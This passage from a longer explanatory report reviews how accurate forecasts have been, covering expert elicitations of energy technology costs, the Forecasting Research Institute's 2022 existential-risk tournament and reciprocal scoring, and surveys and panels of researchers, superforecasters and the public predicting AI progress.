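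The errors on solar and nuclear power suggest that specialists are not always too optimistic about their own technology. Factories make solar panels by the million and can improve them with every batch, while each large reactor is a construction project that takes years. The experts seem to have underestimated how much this difference would affect costs.

### Experts compared with models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021) is the first systematic comparison of expert forecasts with simple models. Meng, Way and colleagues compared forecasts for six energy technologies, for which they had both elicitations and later costs, with what each technology cost in 2019. The models used Wright's law or a version of Moore's law, which assumes that costs fall at a steady rate over time. The researchers gave the models only the data available at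 the time of each forecast, at most ten years before 2019.

The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely than the experts' to contain the 2019 cost, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a statement from CMCC, an Italian research centre involved in the work. The models' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods produced middle estimates that were too high for five of the six.

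One advantage of the models is that they generally produce wider ranges than experts do, as Meng and colleagues found in a separate set of forecasts for 2030 covering ten technologies. A model's range reflects how irregularly costs have changed in the past, whereas experts have to imagine how they could be wrong.

The researchers warn against concluding that models are always better. The comparison covered only six technologies, and the same policies and market changes affected most of them. It also left out technologies too new to have a cost record, for which governments most need experts. Even when there is a record, analysts have to decide which costs fall together. *The structure of technological learning* shows for hydrogen equipment that reasonable choices about this can lead to quite different forecasts from the same learning rate.

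### What changes the experts' answers

Nemet and colleagues studied whether the way researchers run an elicitation affects how confident the experts appear. They combined 16 elicitations of 169 experts' estimates of the 2030 costs of nuclear power, solar power, two kinds of bioenergy and carbon capture. For each answer, they divided the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles by the middle estimate. For example, a range from $0.40 to $1.00 with a middle estimate of $0.60 gives a result of 1. The average was 0.87 in an earlier version of the study, although a few extremely wide ranges raised it.

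Experts who answered in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by post, after adjusting for differences in technology, background and assumed research spending. The coefficients imply ranges about 37% wider for solar power and 58% wider for nuclear power. The in-person ranges were wider mainly because the best-case costs were lower, while the worst-case costs did not differ consistently. Good interviewers seem to get experts to think of more ways a technology could succeed. This is encouraging for solar power, where the experts' main mistake was ruling out very low prices. But experts were not randomly assigned to interviews, so those who agreed to a long one may have been more open-minded to begin with.

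Academics gave uncertainty ranges about 12% wider than people in industry did, mostly because of the nuclear experts. Europeans gave ranges about 12% narrower than Americans did, mostly because of the biofuel experts. When researchers told the experts to assume higher spending on research, their best-case cost estimates fell, but their ranges did not consistently narrow.

These results concern the specialists' confidence, not their accuracy. They show that the same specialists might have reported quite different uncertainty if someone had interviewed them in person instead of sending an online survey. A telephone poll, in which people have a few seconds to answer and nobody asks how they could be wrong, is a much weaker method than any of these.

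### Knowledge from outside engineering

Many of the things that the solar and wind experts missed were not engineering matters, including subsidies, auctions and the scale of Chinese manufacturing. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* makes the similar point that how fast people adopt solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars depends on non-technical conditions that differ from country to country. Specialists may know little about such matters, so even an expert in solar cells is partly a non-specialist on questions about a whole power grid. Many of Curtright's experts were unfamiliar with the capacity factor, a plant's average output as a share of its maximum, which is needed to work out what a panel's electricity will cost.

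In 2021, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed that technical experts work in turns with people who understand public policy and the adoption of new technologies, with each group revising its judgements in light of the other's. As a first step, they ran a pilot study in which some forecasters received briefings on political, economic and social factors that might affect a technology. These forecasters gave wider ranges than those who had no help.

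A wider range is not necessarily better, even though experts' ranges are usually too narrow. Anyone can avoid missing by saying that a panel will cost between nothing and a thousand dollars. Statisticians therefore score an 80% range by adding its width to ten times the distance by which the outcome missed it. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a range of 30 to 50 cents before a briefing and 20 to 60 cents after it.

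| Actual price | Score before the briefing | Score after the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 45 cents | 20 | 40 |
| 25 cents | 20 + 10 × 5 = 70 | 40 |

If these were the only possible prices, the wider range would be better only if the chance of 25 cents were above 40%. The pilot showed that briefings make people less sure, but researchers can't tell whether people widened their ranges in the right direction until they see the outcomes. For example, a briefing about political obstacles might lead people to raise the top of their range when the price turns out to be unexpectedly low.

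How much policy experts can help depends partly on how well they can predict policy. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, warns that on some topics no expert knows enough to make an informed prediction. Government support for an industry in 2050 may be one of them. In Tetlock's earlier research, political specialists struggled to beat simple rules even a few years ahead. Still, a policy expert could tell an engineer that subsidies might grow a hundredfold or disappear, and a forecast that allows for both possibilities may be more honest than one that ignores them.

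A different approach is to ask engineers only about engineering. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much builders must adapt it to each site, and the researchers use these ratings to choose a learning rate from the records of similar technologies. When Sievert's team tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind turbines and solar thermal plants, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. This is promising, but those costs were already known, and the method has not yet been shown to work for a technology whose future costs are still unknown.

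None of this shows that the public would have forecast energy costs better. Most people know no more about electricity auctions, industrial finance and Chinese manufacturing than about solar cells. Nobody put the questions from these energy studies to a sample of the public, so we can't measure the difference directly. The nearest comparison, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021), covers another field and a much shorter period. It asked experts and lay people in Britain about infections and deaths by the end of 2020. Fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the experts' ranges, which should have contained 75% of them. Lay people, including those in the top quarter on a numeracy test, were less accurate and even more overconfident.

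## The 2022 tournament on existential risks and its first results

The Forecasting Research Institute has made the comparison that the energy studies lack. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and the institute also surveyed college graduates on some of the same questions. The main subjects were artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease, with forecasts extending to 2100. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people's accuracy over two or three years was linked to their beliefs about risks many decades ahead.

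### Months of argument

The institute counts 172 questions, while *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts 59, presumably because many questions asked about several dates. For example, participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. "Extinction" included any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

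Participants first worked alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. In the fourth, participants could read another team's arguments and revise their forecasts one last time. Teams had to write down the strongest arguments for their median forecast and for higher and lower ones. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, and for explanations that helped other people forecast better.

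Few participants changed their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert ended with a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Some participants later blamed the format. They had worked for months before the two groups met, and they found it hard to argue about complicated subjects in comment threads with anonymous strangers. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

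The experts were also an unusual selection. They included 32 specialists in AI but only 12 each in biological and nuclear risks and nine in climate, and the other 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long made preventing human extinction a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who spend months discussing existential risks probably take them more seriously than most of their colleagues do, so the experts' estimates for 2100 can't be taken to represent the views of their professions.

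### What the accuracy figures mean

By mid-2025, 38 questions had answers. The errors could not be averaged directly because the questions used different units, such as dollars for the price of hydrogen and points for a mathematics test. Researchers usually deal with this by dividing each error by the spread of people's errors on that question. The institute therefore reports accuracy in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a participant's score and the average.

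The last column of the table translates the gaps into ranks, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations | Equivalent to moving from the middle of the participants to |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate group of participants against the least accurate | 0.18 | The 57th percentile |
| Median of all forecasts against the typical individual | About 1 | The 84th percentile |
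| Educated public against the median participant | −1.82 | The 3rd percentile |

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate, and chance could easily explain the small difference between them. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's because individual errors partly cancelled out.

These figures measure people's accuracy only relative to each other. Suppose the median participant had a Brier score of 0.15 and the standard deviation was 0.05. The public would then score 0.24, about the same as someone who answers 50% to every question. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the public would score 0.17, and few users of the forecasts would notice the difference from the median.

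Comparing the forecasts with simple rules shows more about how hard the questions were. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either the no-change forecast or a rule that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts did not beat the trend rule, and there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Suppose ten events each have a 2% chance of happening before the deadline. There is an 82% chance that none happens, in which case the no-change forecast gets a perfect score and beats a forecaster who correctly said 2% each time. Forecasts like this are hardest to beat over short periods. In Tetlock's 25-year study, where more had time to change, both generalists and specialists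 comfortably beat the no-change forecast.

### The educated public

Williams, who summarised the tournament's questions about the future of humanity for the institute, describes a public survey that ran alongside the tournament. The respondents were college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. They answered only some of the tournament's questions and did not have to give reasons. They are almost certainly the "educated public" of the accuracy comparison. If so, their deficit of 1.82 standard deviations may rest on fewer than 38 questions, and part of it may reflect less effort. Survey respondents had no reason to work as hard as tournament participants, who could spend months on research and discussion. One participant recorded spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast.

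The deficit also applies to individual forecasts, whereas a poll reports a group's combined answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a separate test in which the public's median forecast once ranked second, behind superforecasters and ahead of every AI model tested up to then. No domain experts took part, and AI models have since overtaken the public. But the result suggests that much of the error in individual answers can cancel out, at least on short-range questions. We would need to score the graduates' median on the tournament's questions to judge how useful a poll of them would have been in 2022.

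However, some of the graduates' long-range answers look like shared errors, which taking the median does not remove. Their median date for human extinction was 2500, and their median for the number of people still to be born was 9 billion. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, 9 billion people would be born in about 70 years. Williams points out that even if women had only 1.2 children each on average, far fewer than now, more than 10 billion people would be born before 2200. The two medians are therefore hard to reconcile, although they can come from different people, so no single respondent necessarily contradicted themselves.

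Superforecasters put human extinction at the year 15,000, with 500 billion births before then, and experts put it at 6261, with 135 billion. Both birth figures are about a quarter to a third of what the present birth rate would produce by those dates, a gap that falling birth rates could easily explain. The public's figure is about a seventh of what the present rate would produce by its date. Researchers can compare forecasts in this way without waiting for the outcome, although the comparison can't show who is right about extinction.

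The wording of the questions mattered even more. When the institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in ...") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower, a gap too large for any plausible difference in belief to explain. People asked for a percentage may feel that they should choose a number between 1 and 99, while those asked for odds may think of lotteries. The examples of very unlikely events that respondents could use as a guide may also have lowered the answers. One of the institute's staff expected the effect to be smaller among experts, who had mostly thought about the risks before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but the tournament did not test this.

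On more familiar subjects, the graduates' forecasts were close to those of the experts and superforecasters. The graduates expected 60% of the world's population to live under autocracy in 2100, compared with 55% for the experts and 65.5% for the superforecasters. Tournament participants had seen the current figure, about 71%, and if the graduates saw it too, all three groups had the same sensible starting point. Nobody can yet tell which group is closest, but the graduates' answers were least believable when they had to give a number without anything familiar to compare it with.

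### Too little AI progress, too much clean technology

Both superforecasters and experts badly underestimated AI progress on four questions. Three were about how well AI models would do on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (school and university subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

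| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no events, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both scores are very poor, although the experts gave the actual outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The same improvements in large language models led to all four results, so together they provide little more evidence than one big surprise would.

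On climate technology, the forecasters were wrong in the opposite direction and overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also forecast how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air that year. Superforecasters' median was 320,000 tonnes and experts' was 600,000 tonnes, but the actual figure was about 10,000 tonnes.

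A forecast that removal capacity would not change from 2022 would have been almost exactly right, and closer than either the superforecasters' or the experts'. Plants around the world could capture close to 10,000 tonnes a year in 2022, and the largest, in Iceland, had a capacity of about 4,000 tonnes. Reaching the superforecasters' figure within two years would have taken about 80 plants of that size or one enormous new one. One company planned to open a plant in Texas in 2024 that could capture up to 500,000 tonnes a year, but it missed that date. Experts may have been further off because they knew about such plans and believed them.

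In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, just as specialists in Japan's Delphi surveys had expected more than their colleagues from neighbouring fields. This made the experts more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on clean technology. The overall tie may therefore depend partly on the mix of questions. More questions about AI would probably have put the experts ahead, and more about hydrogen and carbon removal would have favoured the superforecasters. For a particular technology, it may still matter which group a policymaker asks.

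No one can also correct for a general bias towards optimism or pessimism, because the errors run in both directions. Solar specialists in 2007 greatly underestimated a clean technology, and climate experts in 2022 greatly overestimated two others. Carbon removal still depended on a few large construction projects, like nuclear power and unlike solar panels.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

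The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate participants had mostly put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the least accurate had mostly put it at 10%, we would have some reason to lean towards 1%. Without such a pattern, the tournament's short-run scores give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 1% to the experts' 6%, or the reverse.

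These results don't show that short-run skill is useless at long range. The institute compared short-run accuracy with long-run beliefs, because nobody can measure long-run accuracy yet. If the best possible estimate from today's evidence were 3%, skilled forecasters might all say about 3% while unskilled ones scattered evenly between 1% and 5%. The correlation between skill and estimated risk would then be zero, even though skill carried over perfectly. The accurate forecasters would, however, agree with each other more closely than the rest did.

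The scores are also too noisy to detect a modest link. *The forecasting proficiency test*, an article by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes about 100 separate questions to distinguish skill from lucky guesses, and only 38 had resolved here. Luck in the scores shrinks any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill).

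If a quarter of the variation reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. That is about the smallest correlation researchers can distinguish from chance with 169 people. For the 30 or so AI experts alone, the threshold is above 0.35.

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. When the organisers compared the participants most and least concerned about AI, they found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators. This also makes the long-term forecasts harder to test, because if two people give the same forecasts for 2024, the results for 2024 can't show which of them is right about 2100.

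Errors in opposite directions may also have hidden a link between accuracy and worry about AI. Someone who expects technology to change quickly would have been more accurate on the AI questions and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon removal. If such people also worry more about AI, their overall accuracy could be average even though their AI forecasts were better than most.

The surprise on AI doesn't settle the dispute about its dangers either. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225% among the superforecasters who answered. On this assumption, their median for human extinction by 2100 rose to 1%, and the experts'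 median rose from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters who have since come to expect faster progress should presumably raise their estimates, but most of the disagreement remains even when both groups assume the same technology. They disagree about what such systems would do and whether people could control them, which tests of mathematics or reading don't measure.

Even in 2100, it may be unclear which forecasters were right. If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance will have a Brier score of 0.0001 and one who gave it 6% will have 0.0036, both of which look excellent. An observer who had thought the two views equally plausible should then favour the lower one by only 51 to 49. Nobody will be left to score the forecasts if humanity goes extinct. Long-range forecasts of less extreme outcomes, such as solar power's share of electricity, are much easier to learn from.

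### Paying people to predict each other

Prizes for accuracy don't work when forecasters will die before the answer is known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to these risks because feedback is slow and good short-run substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of other superforecasters and experts, and they earned rewards for predicting those forecasts accurately.

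The method relies on forecasters expecting each other to be competent. Suppose three people must forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after weeks of careful modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if everybody knows that at least one person will do the careful work, and that careful work leads to the same answer, 500 million is the only answer that can win.

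Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this in June 2021 on questions that would resolve within the month, including COVID-19 cases, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. They randomly divided 1,284 people recruited online into three groups, each with five prizes of $100. The prizes would go to the most accurate forecasters in the first group, to those whose forecasts came closest to a panel of superforecasters' in the second, and to people drawn by lot in the third. The best guesses of the first two groups were almost equally accurate, with median errors 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations below the lottery group's average error. The lottery group's own median was 0.34 below that average, which a few very large errors had raised. When the researchers scored whole ranges instead of best guesses, people rewarded for predicting the panel did slightly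 worse than those rewarded for accuracy, but still better than the lottery group.

This shows that the reward makes people try, and that trying helps when the panel is accurate. The panel's superforecasters were more accurate than any of the three groups, so predicting their answers was a good way to get close to the truth. Nobody knows whether a panel's answers about 2100 are close to the truth, and rewarding forecasters for matching them can only bring their forecasts closer to the panel's.

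A second study by Karger and colleagues shows that two teams that never communicate can agree with each other and still share a large error, even over a few months. In August 2020, two separate teams of experienced forecasters estimated how much different American policies would reduce deaths from COVID-19. Their rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' median for total American deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of that September.

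Reciprocal scoring can also reward people for ignoring what they know. A biologist who had heard about Dolly the sheep before the announcement would have earned more by repeating the later cloning date that less informed colleagues were likely to give. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This can work for a fact in an obscure article, but the other team has no way to find an unpublished experiment. In the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a later survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though they put the average difference at only about 15%.

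The 2022 tournament avoided some of this distortion by asking participants for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's. But it seems to have given them little financial reason to work hard on their own estimates for 2100, except where that helped them guess everyone else's.

Hadshar reports that people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction. The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, but the median among the fifth with the best reciprocal scores was 0.088%. For AI experts the corresponding figures were 3% and 0.24%, though the second comes from only five people. If skill at predicting other people's forecasts indicates skill at predicting the distant future, these results favour the lower estimates.

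Superforecasters' better reciprocal scores may reflect familiarity with each other rather than foresight. They outperformed experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters form a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years. An expert who shared their low estimates would also have found it easier to guess what they would say.

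Reciprocal scores therefore give some reason to believe the less worried side, while short-run accuracy favours neither. The institute plans to compare accuracy in 2024 with accuracy in 2030 and 2050. The 2030 results will be the first chance to see which measure better identifies people who can forecast eight years ahead.

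## Forecasts of AI by researchers, forecasters and the public

AI researchers, superforecasters and the public have all estimated when machines will be able to do most human work, and many of their dates are decades away. Survey teams have worded the question differently since 2012, and the answers vary a lot with the wording as well as with who answers. Most of the dates are still in the future, but a panel that began in 2025 already has outcomes for some of its forecasts.

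### The first surveys

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom emailed 549 people with an interest in AI. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers from the 170 who replied were 2022, 2040 and 2075. But 72 of them came from conferences on artificial general intelligence, which probably attract people who expect it soon. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers replied, and their median year for a 50% chance was 2050.

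In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI to find out whether expertise made any difference. More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after making their prediction. Experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, which suggested that AI researchers knew nothing useful about the date.

Armstrong and Sotala based that comparison on a spreadsheet column they had misread, an error that the research group AI Impacts later discovered and they accepted. The column recorded how each forecaster had justified the date, for example by appealing to expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert. When AI Impacts sorted the same kind of data by profession, people working on artificial general intelligence gave earlier dates than other AI researchers did. This resembles Japan's Delphi surveys, in which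 the people working on a technology were the most hopeful about it.

### A year or a probability, tasks or occupations

Katja Grace and colleagues have run the largest surveys of AI researchers. In 2016, 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some gave the year for a stated probability, and others gave the probability for a stated number of years. Another group first considered particular jobs, including lorry driver, surgeon and AI researcher, and then estimated when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation.

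| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| When will there be a 50% chance that machines can do every task? | In 40 years |
| How likely is that within 40 years? | 30% |
| When will there be a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation? | In 90 years |

The first two answers conflict. If the chance is the same every year, a 30% chance within 40 years reaches 50% only after 78 years, almost twice as long as the other group said. The third answer is even odder, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Yet among researchers who gave probabilities, the median probability for 20 years ahead was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations.

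Thinking about surgeons probably brings to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. The occupation group also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of the hardest case. Because the wording and the preceding questions both differed between the groups, we can't tell from the survey which mattered more.

For their published dates, Grace's team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. These are the years by which the average gave a 50% chance:

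| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the second survey and the third, and the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years closer. In the 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks produced a date 69 years later. A newspaper that reports "researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" is therefore giving only one of the survey's two very different answers.

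If the researchers had held settled views of the odds for each year, their answers would have matched across question formats. Most must have worked out an answer when they read the question, much as Sturgis and Smith's respondents did with invented bills. But they had relevant knowledge to work from. In 2016 they expected machines to write a passable school essay within about ten years, and to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for American undergraduates, in more than thirty. Both happened earlier than expected, but in the expected order. ChatGPT could write the essay by 2022, and in 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on a recent Putnam paper, on which the best student had scored 90.

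The researchers seem to have held real but imprecise beliefs, closer to "probably this century, possibly the next" than to any particular year. Surveys that use the same wording can still be usefully compared, because a constant framing effect cancels out. The dates in both columns of the table moved sharply earlier in 2023, so researchers did change their minds that year, even though neither column measures exactly what they believed.

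### What Americans expected in 2018

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how likely it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human within 10, 20 and 50 years. The results are in *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their GovAI report.

| By | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
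| 2028 | 30% | 54% | 70% |
| 2038 | 50% | 70% | 88% |
| 2068 | 70% | 88% | 97% |

The answers for 2028 look much like numbers picked at random between 0 and 100, which would have a median of 50% and quartiles of 25% and 75%. People also tend to say "50%" to mean that they have no idea. The answers for 2068 are far from random, however, so most respondents understood that a longer period makes an event more likely. They may have generally expected the technology to come but had little idea when.

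Zhang and Dafoe used Grace's method to combine the answers into a single curve, which reached 50% in 2026, 35 years before the researchers' 2061. Toby Walsh found a similar gap when he surveyed AI experts and readers of a news article about AI. The experts' median year for a 50% chance was 2061, and the readers' was 2039. In Zhang and Dafoe's sample, the 195 people with degrees in computer science or engineering gave a slightly lower probability for 2068 than the rest, with a median of 73%.

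The question format can't explain the gap, since asking for probabilities made researchers give later dates. The definitions might explain part of it. Grace asked researchers about machines that beat human workers at every task, whereas Zhang and Dafoe asked the public about machines that beat the median human at "almost all" tasks. GovAI doubts that this difference mattered much, partly because an earlier pilot survey with another definition also produced early dates. But the pilot's definition required machines only as capable as an average person, which is also easier than beating every worker, so the pilot doesn't settle the point.

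By December 2026 machines could not do almost all economically relevant tasks, which include plumbing, nursing and other physical work. The public's forecast of 2026 was therefore too early, but it will be closer than the researchers' 2061 if such machines arrive before the middle of 2043. That would not necessarily show insight into AI, because people who expect most technologies early will be nearly right about the ones that arrive quickly. The American public had also expected cures for cancer and AIDS too soon.

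### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started a monthly survey in June 2025 that avoids several of these problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. In those rounds, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

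Everyone answers the same questions, most of which have written rules for deciding the outcome. Respondents also see the current value of what they are forecasting, if there is one, and accurate forecasters can win prizes. In the first three waves, the typical expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the typical superforecaster 90 and the typical member of the public 29. By comparison, Pew Research Center aims for 10 to 15 minutes in its regular online surveys.

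This public sample is more committed than a telephone sample, since most of its members had already worked on projects lasting several weeks for the institute, though the researchers weighted the answers to match the population. The experts were also a selected group. About 280 of the 4,000 people on the organisers' lists joined, along with others whom invitees had recommended. Respondents were more likely than invitees to have ties to effective altruism (28% against 14%) and less likely to work at leading AI laboratories (8% against 18%). Correcting for these differences hardly changed the results, but the correction could not account for differences that nobody recorded.

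The next table gives median forecasts, except for the third row, which gives averages. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days.

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| American working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Chance that by 2040 AI matters at least as much as the Industrial Revolution | 32% | 22% |
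| Sales of newly approved drugs that come from AI-discovered ones, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| American electricity used for AI, 2030 | 7% | About the same |
| Chance that AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% | About the same |

The public expected slower progress than the experts on most questions, but their forecasts overlapped a great deal. A randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time. The experts also disagreed strongly with each other. On questions that asked for ranges, about half of the total variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

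Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. Drug discovery was an exception. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of sales from newly approved drugs by 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

In 2018 the public was much more hopeful about AI than researchers, but that has since reversed. Researchers now forecast earlier dates than they did then, but the type of question may matter too. Zhang and Dafoe asked for a probability with nothing to compare it with, while the panel shows people a starting figure, and people may not move far from it. The panel's starting figure for working hours was 2%, which was probably too low, since a later version of the same study suggested about 4%. Murphy and colleagues checked whether carelessness explains the public's caution.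 Members of the public who had forecast accurately in earlier studies did not expect systematically more or less progress than those who had forecast badly.

### A share of the panel or a chance

The panel's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and can write a prize-winning novel. In one of the panel's most quoted results, the paper originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario being the closest match. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, so the 23% was a forecast of the panel's vote rather than the probability readers had in mind.

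The probability an expert gives to rapid progress can differ widely from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". An expert who is certain that progress will not be rapid, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, should answer 23%. So should an expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress and expects the whole panel to judge correctly whether it happened. If an expert sees a 10% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, the right answer is 18%.

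Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake in November 2025, and the pseudonymous contributor titotal worked through its consequences. The institute then corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, although copies with the old wording still circulate. The correction doesn't settle which question the respondents thought they were answering. The scenario descriptions run to several pages, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

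Ezra Karger, who helps to lead the project, replied that the five main findings do not depend on this item. He also defended asking people to predict the panel's vote, because researchers can score that prediction, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". titotal would ask for the plain probability first, then the scorable question. This design seems better because it adds only one line and separates what people believe about AI from what they believe about their colleagues.

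Bouchard had another objection, which the correction does not address. Respondents could not say that they expected less progress than in the slow scenario, even though it has robots loading dishwashers in some homes and AI doing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. They may also have taken this scenario as a sign of what the organisers considered the minimum, much as poll respondents take hints from the wording of a question about an unfamiliar law.

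In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panellists again forecast the panel's own future opinion, this time whether most of them would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance. If most panellists do come to agree, the experts' median year for that is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065.

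The median year of 2050 for artificial general intelligence leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees it has arrived. With that chance included, the probability is 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% in about 2057. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement, with a median year of 2047.

The eighth wave also repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 means the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means the technology of a century, such as electricity. After nine months, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average had barely changed. About three-quarters of participants were within one point of their earlier answer. The scale has only six levels, so staying within one point is easy, but these participants were clearly not answering at random.

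Short summaries can distort the results even when the question is sound. The institute called superforecasters "bullish" about how soon AI would beat them on a forecasting test, and Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the qualifications it cited were in the institute's own full report.

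### Programming tests and eight-hour tasks

The first outcomes concern the panel's late-2025 forecasts of the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% a few weeks after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

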